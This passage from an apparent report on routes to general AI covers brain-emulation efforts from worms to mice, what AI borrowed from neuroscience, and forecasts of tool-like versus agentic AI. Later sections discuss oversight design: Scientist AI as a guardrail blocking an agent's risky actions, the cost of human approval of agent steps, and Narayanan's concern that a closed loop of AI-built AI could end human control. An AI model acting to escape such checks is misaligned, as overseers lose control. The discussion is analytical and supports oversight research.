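Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, replied that animals do not start from nothing either. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes or hours, which it could never do if it had to learn by twitching its muscles at random. Most of that ability comes from evolution. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train models on the internet. Karpathy calls this "our crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. He describes the resulting models as "ghosts" distilled from human documents, not animals. He thinks they may become more like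 animals with further training, or may stay permanently different, as aeroplanes are from birds, and still change the world.

In the later interview, Patel questioned the analogy. He argued that a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly supply a way of learning, whereas an LLM's training supplies knowledge. Karpathy answered that training supplies both, because a model that predicts enough text also acquires general methods for learning from text. He would like to keep those methods but remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects that models rely on it too heavily.

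The evidence on usefulness favours Karpathy. AI systems that cannot pick up laundry can prove theorems and write large programs, which should not be possible if intelligence had to be built up from a squirrel's abilities. Sutton could reply, as he told Patel, that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance. But Astra also discovered the rules of unfamiliar games and used them to plan. Sutton said in the 2026 interview that he knew of no AI that learns a model of its world and then uses it to plan. Astra is at least a partial counterexample, though its worlds were small grids and it retained nothing after a game ended.

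Robots provide evidence for both sides. Training on videos of human behaviour raised the success rate of Figure's robots from about 9% to 56%, which fits Karpathy's argument. But the weaker version also learned from examples, so the experiment did not compare imitation with trial and error. HALO is evidence against Sutton and Javed's claim that any world people simulate is too small to prepare an agent for the real one, because a thousand simulated homes were enough for it to get around real ones. They have a stronger case on handling objects, where small changes in a scene still cause large drops in success, and on lasting learning, which leading models mostly lack but even a newborn squirrel has.

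None of this refutes Sutton's central claim, because nobody yet understands a squirrel well enough to see how much of human intelligence would follow from that understanding. A fair test would need an agent that starts with little human data, spends months in one place and learns to do things nobody showed it. Oak Lab hopes to have the necessary learning methods within a couple of years. Its longer-term aim is a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning on 20 watts of power. Javed admits that this is impossible with present hardware, because storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years.

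## Attempts to reconstruct and learn from mammal brains

If the engineering claim is right that nobody can build a general mind without knowing how brains work, progress towards AGI depends on neuroscience. Engineers could copy a brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, or use some of its principles in machines that are otherwise quite different. Researchers who try to copy brains have got about as far as the fruit fly. Using principles from brains helped to produce modern AI, but contributed little to the most important recent advances.

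### What copying a brain involves

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe three steps:

1. Record the living brain. Researchers measure how neurons respond while the animal perceives and acts, either with electrodes or with calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow under a microscope.
2. Map the connections. After the animal's death, they preserve its brain chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They image the slices with an electron microscope, and AI traces each neuron from one slice to the next. People then correct the AI's mistakes. The result is a connectome.
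3. Run the model. Programmers give each neuron equations that determine when it fires, connect the neurons according to the map and adjust the unknown numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings. They then test it on new recordings, or connect it to a body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

The aim is to emulate the brain by reproducing the internal causes of its behaviour, rather than only simulate the behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or the emulation might also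 have to include hormones, other brain cells or even individual molecules.

Researchers are much further along with small animals than with mammals. Most of the figures in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | What models cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, from about ten worms | About 50% | Crawling towards food |
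| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Imaged; tracing under way in 2025 | About 80% | Particular circuits and reflexes |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands | Feeding, grooming, seeing motion |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | The cortex, with estimated wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny local samples | The whole brain, with estimated wiring |

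Even the fullest recordings are coarse. Calcium imaging often takes only one to 30 measurements a second, too slow to catch every signal a neuron sends, and recordings last only minutes or hours.

### From worms to flies

British researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, but forty years later nobody has fully emulated a worm. One of the most advanced models, BAAIWorm, includes 96 muscles and 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, and it can crawl in a zigzag towards food. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm model includes neuropeptides, chemicals that carry signals outside the mapped connections and may matter as much as those connections. Worms differ from one another in as many as 40% to 50% of their connections. A model trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity about 20 time steps ahead. Reaching 180 steps would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

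Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. AI did most of the tracing, but UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* puts the human proofreading at 33 person-years. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model in which every neuron follows the same simple equation:

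τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + g

V is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage, τ determines how quickly V returns to V_rest, and g is the input from other neurons. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times a constant that is the same for the whole brain. The strength is positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if it inhibits the second.

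This is a drastic simplification, but it worked for some behaviour. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that help move the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that silencing those neurons in living flies blocked the movement. The model contained no rule about feeding, so the wiring alone must carry a good deal of information about what a circuit does. Another team built 50 models of the fly's visual system from a connectome and trained them all to detect motion. The activity of the simulated neurons agreed almost entirely with 26 earlier studies of living flies, though the training supplied some of the information missing from the connectome.

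In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to pieces of banana, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Its chief executive then announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company had connected Shiu's model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The software reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then move the legs.

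The company acknowledged in this account that its engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the visual activity shown in the video was "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did. It also said the model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, so a full fly and a starving one would respond to sugar in the same way. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* adds that a real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, to turn commands into steps, and that Eon simulated none of them. A short script that told the body to groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

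That objection rules out the video as evidence of an upload. The brain model may still have been useful, but a body that can already walk is a poor test of it. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded by asking researchers to agree on definitions and tests for such claims.

A fly connectome published in September 2026 includes the nerve cord, which Eon left out. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes the map, which covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord and contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. The researchers cut the tissue into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year. Modellers can now follow a circuit from the eyes to the legs, and could in principle replace Eon's borrowed walking controllers with the fly's own wiring. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it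 the largest brain map to date, but a mouse has about 400 times as many neurons.

### The price of a mouse

The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about the size of a grain of sand. The US government began the project in 2016 as a $100 million effort (Zimmer, New York Times, 2025). The mapped tissue contains more than 200,000 cells, 523 million synapses and four kilometres of axons, the long fibres that carry signals to other neurons (Neuroscience News, *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*). About 120,000 of the cells are neurons. The researchers had also recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, which makes the map far more useful to modellers than wiring alone.

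Most of this map still contains errors. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) point out in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that people needed years and more than a million manual corrections to trace about 1,500 of the neurons thoroughly. The whole brain is about 500 times larger than the sample.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse connectome with the technology of the time. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the project could take 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, roughly 3,000 times as much as the first fly brain. A mouse has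 only about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but they are larger and more complicated, so each one is likely to contain more errors to correct.

Asimov Press now considers about $100 million and five years plausible. Three advances account for the difference:

- Expansion microscopy soaks brain tissue in a gel that swells, which pulls its parts away from one another. Fine details then become visible through light microscopes, which are much cheaper to use than electron microscopes.
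- Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers inject viruses that cause each neuron to produce a random selection of 18 marker proteins, which allows 2^18 − 1, or 262,143, combinations. If a trace breaks off at a damaged slice, software can look for the same barcode on the other side.
- Google's PATHFINDER and similar AI tools correct many tracing errors automatically. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the latest methods have cut important error rates by a factor of ten or more, and that proofreading a cubic millimetre now costs about as much as imaging it.

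The lower estimate originally came from E11 Bio, the non-profit company that is developing the barcodes and hopes to help make the map. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, predicted a mouse connectome within five years, assuming that barcode diversity and the volume of tissue would each grow about tenfold a year. In E11's pilot study, barcodes let software trace labelled neurons eight times as far before making a mistake. But a whole mouse brain is 50,000 times larger than the hundredth of a cubic millimetre the study covered, so the volume would have to grow tenfold almost five times in a row. The barcodes also need to become more diverse, because one in five neurons in the pilot shared its barcode with another, and in a whole mouse brain each of the 262,143 combinations would occur more than 250 times on average.

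The older estimate is therefore out of date, but nobody has yet shown that the newer one is achievable. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, by about March 2028, which is well over a year before E11 expects anyone to have the wiring map.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain would fill more than two zettabytes, at least 2,000 times as much as those of a mouse brain. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle that helped to map the cubic millimetre, says this rules out electron microscopy of a whole human brain. It hopes instead to trace the largest axons at lower resolution.

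### Why a wiring map is not enough

Neuroscientists have argued for years about how much a complete map would explain. In a public debate in 2012, Sebastian Seung, who later co-led the fly brain project, said such a map could reveal the brain's computations. J. Anthony Movshon answered that someone could know every connection and still not understand how electrical signals become thought and behaviour.

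The fly model showed that Seung was partly right, but most of a brain's properties are missing from its wiring map. The map does not directly give the strength of a connection or how quickly a neuron responds. Fly connectomes leave out electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from one cell to another, so they may be missing whole pathways. They also leave out neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which can change how an entire circuit behaves without altering its wiring. And a map records a single moment, while the connections in a living brain change as the animal learns. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, told The Transmitter that this ability to change is what defines a brain.

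Recordings can supply some of the missing numbers, but often not all of them. Suppose that neurons A and B both excite neuron C, and that C's total input is

w_A × a + w_B × b

where a and b are the firing rates of A and B, and w_A and w_B are the strengths of their connections to C. If A and B always fire together at the same rate, a recording shows only the sum of the two strengths. A model with strengths of 4 and 1 would fit the data exactly as well as one with 2 and 3. But if the animal met a situation in which only A fired, C's input in the first model would be twice as large as in the second. To find out which is right, an experimenter has to switch A on or off separately, for instance with light. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to perturb neurons systematically as well as watch them, and to collect the wiring, activity and chemistry of the same individual animals.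 Very few such datasets exist.

Mapping a dead mouse brain is slow and expensive, but recording a whole living one in this way may be physically impossible for the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues propose instead to learn how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then apply the rules to mammals. Early evidence from the fly is discouraging. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University compared models with recordings and found that cell types with similar connections did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin thinks that connectome models can roughly describe what a brain area does but are unreliable for individual cell types.

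An approximate copy might still be good enough. One commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* observes that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete or round off many of their weights, and expects brains to be at least as tolerant. Another replies that random errors tend to cancel out, but errors that affect every neuron in the same way do not. For example, a tiny amount of LSD changes how the whole brain behaves. The second argument is stronger for neuromodulators, because a model that omits them makes the same kind of error everywhere.

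### Simulating mammal brains without a full map

Several groups have tried to simulate mammal brains using estimated wiring. Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 and said in 2009 that scientists could build a working model of a human brain within ten years. In 2015 the project published a simulation of a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons, using connections generated mostly from statistical rules. The European Union started the Human Brain Project in 2013, also under Markram, with a planned budget of about a billion euros. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested about its aims and management in 2014, and new leaders shifted it towards shared tools. The project ended in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. It produced detailed brain atlases and a computing platform for researchers, but no simulated human brain. The Blue Brain Project closed in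 2024.

These projects are a good reason to distrust confident timetables. They are weaker evidence that copying a brain is impossible, because they began long before anyone had mapped even a cubic millimetre of cortex in detail.

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers presented a simulation of the mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. SciTechDaily reports that the simulation has nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and that it models each neuron's branches as well as its firing. The wiring came from databases of cell types and connections, not from one mouse, and the model leaves out most of the brain's other 60 million neurons. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called it a technical milestone. His colleague Tadashi Yamazaki said it was only the first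 step, because the details are crucial in such models.

Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, as many as in a human brain. According to Asimov Press, they used 14,000 graphics processors, which ran the model at 1/120th of real speed. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number, so the model was not a copy of anyone's brain.

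A project at Stanford University aims to model the brain from scans of its activity rather than a map of its wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, and train an AI model on them. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) says the volunteers will watch, listen, remember and describe scenes, first in an MRI scanner that can locate activity to within about a millimetre and then in a device that can time it to a thousandth of a second. The researchers hypothesise that a model trained to match both kinds of scan, along with people's behaviour, will reveal activity in finer detail than either scan can.

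Private donors are funding the project, and The Transmitter notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. The finer detail is the most doubtful part. A cubic millimetre of human cortex mapped in 2024 contained about 16,000 neurons, and when a scan averages over thousands of cells, many different patterns of activity among them could produce the same reading. Like the model trained on a diary, a model trained on scans could predict familiar kinds of data well but get the causes wrong. It may still be valuable to doctors, who often need to predict a brain's response more than they need to copy the brain.

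The term "digital twin" also overstates what it is. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a 2026 review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues, who reserve the term for a model of one person that researchers keep updating as that person's brain changes. They argue that a twin's quality depends on what scientists can measure in a living brain, regardless of how many neurons a computer can simulate.

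### What AI took from neuroscience

Borrowing ideas from brains has a much better record than reconstructing them, and it has never required anything close to a complete understanding of them. The idea of computing with networks of simple units came from neuroscience. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) lists many later ideas that AI took from neuroscience, two of which have been especially important.

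Convolution, the basis of most image recognition in the 2010s, resembles processing in the visual cortex, where each neuron responds to a small patch of the scene and neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring patches. A convolutional network slides one small filter, such as an edge detector, across the whole picture. It therefore needs far fewer weights than a network that learns to detect edges separately at each position.

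The other is learning from errors in predicting reward, which underlies much of reinforcement learning. A program estimates the value V of each situation, meaning how much reward it expects from then on. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates

δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than expected and the program raises its estimate for s. If δ is negative, it lowers it. Experiments on how animals learn to associate a signal with food inspired this method. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine neurons behave much like δ: they fire more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected one fails to arrive. The method came from watching animals behave, and it then helped to explain the brain.

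Replay is a less clear case of AI borrowing from the brain. Rats' brains repeat patterns of activity from earlier experiences while the animals rest, and DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing program learned from stored records of its past games. DeepMind described this as inspired by biology. But to make better use of scarce data, the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced the technique by 1992, two years before the best-known study of replay in sleeping rats.

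Much of what makes language models work came from engineering. Developers train them by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, and nobody knows how brains solve the same problem. Google researchers designed the transformer, the network behind nearly all LLMs, for machine translation in 2017. Its central operation is attention. Stanford HAI's essay traces earlier attention networks to human psychology, but attention in a transformer is a weighted average over the words in a text, and it became popular largely because graphics processors can calculate it for all the words at once. The other main factor was scale, meaning more data, parameters and computing.

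The same essay predicted in 2018 that training networks from random weights was probably not a feasible way to reach more general, human-like intelligence. LLMs start from random weights and now write software and prove theorems, so the prediction was wrong about generality. It has been more accurate about human-likeness, since these models still need enormous amounts of data and retain little of what they learn while in use.

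### The case for more neuroscience, and the reply from flight

Supporters of NeuroAI, the attempt to base AI more closely on neuroscience, think brains already have the abilities that AI still lacks. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case, following a workshop with researchers from both fields. Animals learn over seconds, hours and years, and their brains consolidate new memories during sleep with little damage to old ones. Animals control movement in layers, from millisecond reflexes in the spinal cord to long-term plans in the cortex, and neuromodulators adjust many circuits together as circumstances change. Brains also use very little power, because they compute with the physics of their own cells instead of simulating it on a digital machine.

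Fellous and colleagues go further and suggest that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They accept that LLMs may already show "simulated" general intelligence, but think embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. Their main evidence is that all the agents we agree are intelligent have bodies. This has the same weakness as Seth's observation that every known conscious system is alive. The claim is also hard to test unless its supporters can name a task that a system with only simulated intelligence would fail.

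The usual reply is that aeroplanes fly faster and higher than any bird without having feathers or flapping their wings. Wilbur Wright learned from watching how buzzards kept their balance, and the Wright brothers' aircraft turned by twisting its wings. But the brothers also tested about 200 small wings in a wind tunnel, and they flew in 1903 without understanding how a bird's muscles and nerves control its flight. By analogy, engineers need to know what makes intelligence possible, and studying brains is only one way to find out.

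LLMs are good evidence for the reply. They make the contrast that Dietrich and colleagues drew between lighting a fire and building a mind look much less secure. Training a model is more like lighting a fire than they allowed, in that developers set up the network, the data and the training method, and abilities then appear that nobody designed in detail or can fully explain.

The analogy is weaker when the goal is to match everything a bird can do. No aeroplane can land on a twig, find its own fuel or repair a damaged wing, and an engineer who wanted those abilities would have good reason to study birds. Similarly, the engineering claim is false for broad verbal and mathematical ability but still open for a mammal-like general mind. Even there, neuroscience may help without being necessary. Sutton's proposal to give each weight its own learning speed resembles the complex synapses of real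 brains, but engineers can test it before anyone works out how those synapses function.

### Copying without understanding

Copying a brain would not require understanding how it produces behavior. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares an emulated brain to software that lets a laptop run games for the Nintendo 64 console. The programmers of such software have to know exactly how the console's processor and memory behave, but they don't need to know anything about the games. Similarly, people copying a mouse brain would have to know how its neurons and synapses work and which details they could safely omit, but they would not need a theory of how a mouse decides to leave its nest.

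The sceptical view that scientists cannot replicate what they do not completely understand is therefore too strong. The main obstacles to copying a mammal are missing measurements and uncertainty about which of them matter. A faithful copy of a mouse brain in a suitable body would have a better claim than any LLM to be a mammal-like general mind, even if it could not do office work, its makers could not explain it, and philosophers still disagreed about whether it was conscious.

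Asimov Press quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", as a reason to build copies of mammal brains. The developers of LLMs have found that creating something does not guarantee understanding it. But a copy would be much easier to study than a mouse, because researchers could stop it, change one connection and run the same moment again. Such experiments might show which parts of a brain do what, which engineers would need to know to combine a squirrel's way of learning with a language model's knowledge.

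## The case for advanced but non-general AI, checked against systems in use

Engineers might see little reason to build a mammal-like general mind, even if they learned how. A company that wants its invoices checked has no use for a machine with drives of its own. Several researchers therefore expect AI to become extremely capable without becoming general. They base this more on what people will want and allow than on any limit to what machines can do. But they mean different things by "not general", so the same evidence can support one forecast and refute another.

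| Forecast | What its supporters expect | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Many systems that each do one job, and no single system that does them all | One system that does most of the jobs |
| Tool | General-purpose models that people direct and that have no goals of their own | Wide use of systems that choose their own goals |
| Non-mammal | Broad ability, perhaps with long unsupervised work, but without a mammal's lasting learning, drives and physical skill | A broad system that has these as well |

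People often conflate these forecasts. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, writes that all existing AI is undoubtedly domain-specific, including large language models. But Rehak's main argument is that people set these systems' purposes, which supports the tool forecast and has no bearing on how many domains a model covers. Rehak also describes general AI as having motivation, consciousness and emotions, so anything without them counts as narrow by definition. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, instead reasons from narrowness to tool status, claiming that AI narrower than humans will remain a tool while a true AGI could act as an independent agent. Todd may be right, but a self-driving car is already more independent than a chatbot and far narrower.

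### General ability from many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most detailed version of the specialist forecast, describing AI as a growing collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A system that translates a document fits this definition, but one that tries to make a company as rich as possible, by any means and forever, does not.

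Drexler explains how a collection of such services could become general:

1. AI gradually automates human tasks.
2. AI research and development consists of human tasks, such as designing a network, choosing its settings and testing it, so AI gradually automates those as well.
3. Building a new service then becomes a service. Some systems interpret a client's request and ask for clarification, others propose and test designs, and others monitor the finished product and upgrade it.
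4. When someone needs a job done that no existing system can do, these systems build one that can. The collection as a whole could eventually do almost anything, though none of its members could.

Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". No system has to rewrite itself, because the systems that develop products are separate from the products. A translation system could know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, and use that knowledge only to translate better. Drexler concludes that people would have remarkably little incentive to build a self-improving AGI agent, since a service that develops new services would already supply whatever they wanted from one.

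This separation is also a reason not to take animals as the model for AI. Every squirrel has to learn for itself, but a developer of self-driving cars can collect millions of miles of experience a day from a whole fleet. It can then train one system on that experience and send the result to every car, so the cars themselves don't need to learn anything.

Drexler's work offers little support to anyone who expects AI to stay limited. He thinks the services could become superintelligent and regards the collection as a form of general intelligence. He denies only that this intelligence has to belong to a single agent.

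The report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that it neglected foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses, and gave the impression that people would train a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy. Drexler conceded much of this in 2023. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but large language models showed that one general technology could provide many of them. They also weakened his argument that combining so many abilities in one system would be too complicated. But he pointed out that a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role, through further training or just a prompt. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an organised group of task-focused ones, though he thought people would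 probably build powerful single agents anyway.

The forecast that the components would be specialists was wrong, since one model can now write a contract, debug a program and explain a scan. Drexler's account of how people would organise the components has proved more accurate. Developers still do most of the training before release, and customers mostly use the trained models for bounded jobs. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* points out that Drexler says too little about when people might still want agents.

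### Slow adoption under human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defended the tool forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should control, and that it will transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

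They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, and both from the time people and organisations take to change how they work. A laboratory can improve its methods suddenly, but the later stages can only go so fast. AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and better data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let them crash millions of times to learn. Electric power took about 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

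Where mistakes have serious consequences, the AI in use can be decades behind research. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables, and none used a transformer. There are good reasons for caution. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

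In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) apply the argument to programming, where AI is most capable and few regulations restrict it. They compare such work to a sandwich. People decide what to build, execute the plan, and deliver a result that someone takes responsibility for. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that greater capability alone will not automate the other two.

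They also qualified their position. In the 2025 essay, they rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly accelerates and saw no need to look beyond them. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take this possibility seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human institutions will set the pace of social change. In a note that September, Narayanan predicted there would be no sudden break even if AI could do every task that anyone can clearly specify, because people would still do the hard-to-define work between tasks. But he thought a closed loop of AI research without people could end human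 control, and that governments would do better to regulate such a loop than to limit computing power.

These changes make the forecast more plausible but also more conditional. The forecast is now that AI will remain under human control as long as people do not hand over the process of building it. As in the original version, continued human employment would be weak evidence about whether AI is general. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that whenever AI automates a task, the task's price will fall and people will move on to other work, so on their view employment could continue at almost any level of machine ability. Their more specific predictions are better tests. They wrote in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) disputes both predictions.

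### Building tools on purpose

Some researchers want to design advanced AI so that the tool forecast comes true. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed recent proposal, Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero that year to develop it.

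Scientist AI would have two parts. One would generate theories that might explain the available data and estimate how probable each of them is. The other would use the theories to answer questions. Neither would have goals in the world or act on its own answers. To estimate the chance that something is true, the system would average over the theories instead of relying on the best one:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer if theory T is true) × P(T, given the data)

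The averaging matters most when Scientist AI serves as a guardrail for a separate AI agent. For example, the agent might propose an action that has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm under one theory and a 20% chance under another. If the first theory has a probability of 90% and the second 10%, the average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action. If the guardrail used only the more probable theory, it would allow the action.

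Whether a question-answering system stays passive depends on the set-up around it. If a program repeatedly asks it which action would raise profits most and automatically carries out each answer, the program and the system together form an agent. Keeping Scientist AI passive would therefore depend on people not connecting it in this way, and they may have strong reasons to connect it.

### Why tools might lose to agents

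The standard reply to proposals for tool AI is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. The economic half of its argument is that a tool is slow and expensive if a person must approve every step, so companies that remove the person will undercut those that don't. For example, a job with 50 one-minute steps takes 50 minutes without approvals, but more than nine hours if a person needs ten minutes to approve each step.

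Branwen also argues that a system that can choose its own actions learns and reasons better, because it can decide which data to collect, which experiment to run and what to spend its computing time on. On this view, a pure tool would be less capable as well as slower. For example, suppose a material melts at one of 1,024 temperature settings. An agent that always tests the middle of the remaining range will find the right one in ten tests. A passive system that receives ten readings at random settings will usually have more than a hundred candidates left.

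In his report, Drexler partly answers the point about learning. Developers can let a system explore and experiment during training, then sell a product that does only a bounded task, so they can get the benefits of acting without giving the product open-ended aims. Drexler also argues that competition gives leaders little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, since they can get fast advice from AI and still make the choice themselves. This is convincing for a decision that takes a board a month, but less so for a battle or a cyberattack, where the side that waits for a human decision may lose, or for someone who wants a machine that earns money unattended.

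The economic point also depends on the cost of mistakes. Checking a step is worthwhile when

p × L > c

where p is the probability of an error that the check would catch, L is the loss it would cause and c is the cost of checking. If a check costs $5 and the agent makes one such error in 1,000 steps, checking is a waste of money when an error costs $1,000, because the expected loss is only $1. It is well worth doing when an error costs $100,000. Branwen's argument should therefore hold first for work like programming, where tests catch many faults and people can undo most of the rest, and much later for surgery. People can also check results instead of steps. In the 50-step job, a single 20-minute review at the end would bring the total to 70 minutes and keep most of the savings.

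Branwen was right that people would want AI that acts, but an AI can act without having goals of its own. An agent that spends a night repairing a program at a user's request has far more autonomy than Google Maps, yet the user still chose the goal. The success of such agents refutes Karnofsky's version of the tool forecast but not Narayanan and Kapoor's.

### What people use AI for

The laboratories' own records are the best evidence of how people use general-purpose models. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues used software to classify a large sample of messages, so that no person had to read them. By July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Nearly 80% of its use was for practical guidance, finding information or writing. Users wanted information or advice in 49% of messages, and in 40% they wanted the model to produce something,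 such as a draft or code.

One product served all of these purposes, which is hard to reconcile with the specialist forecast. The results fit the tool forecast well, although the study covered consumer accounts and so missed most business use. Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies conversations with its Claude models, found more delegation. The share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little further discussion rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, 77% of use followed an automated pattern. By November 2025, though, consumers had gone back to working with Claude slightly more often than delegating to it.

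Programmers have since moved much further. Newport surveyed more than 300 software developers last winter for *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, and most said they had shifted from writing code to instructing agents. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI's share of new code at Google reached 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve the results. Google is probably well ahead of average. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025.

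Adoption this fast counts against any general claim that organisations take decades to start using AI. Other businesses have found adoption harder. Under the heading "Automation is hard", Evans (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, followed in July by Microsoft and Amazon, set up companies to help customers deploy AI. Customers would need much less of this help if the models could adapt to a new workplace as a capable employee does.

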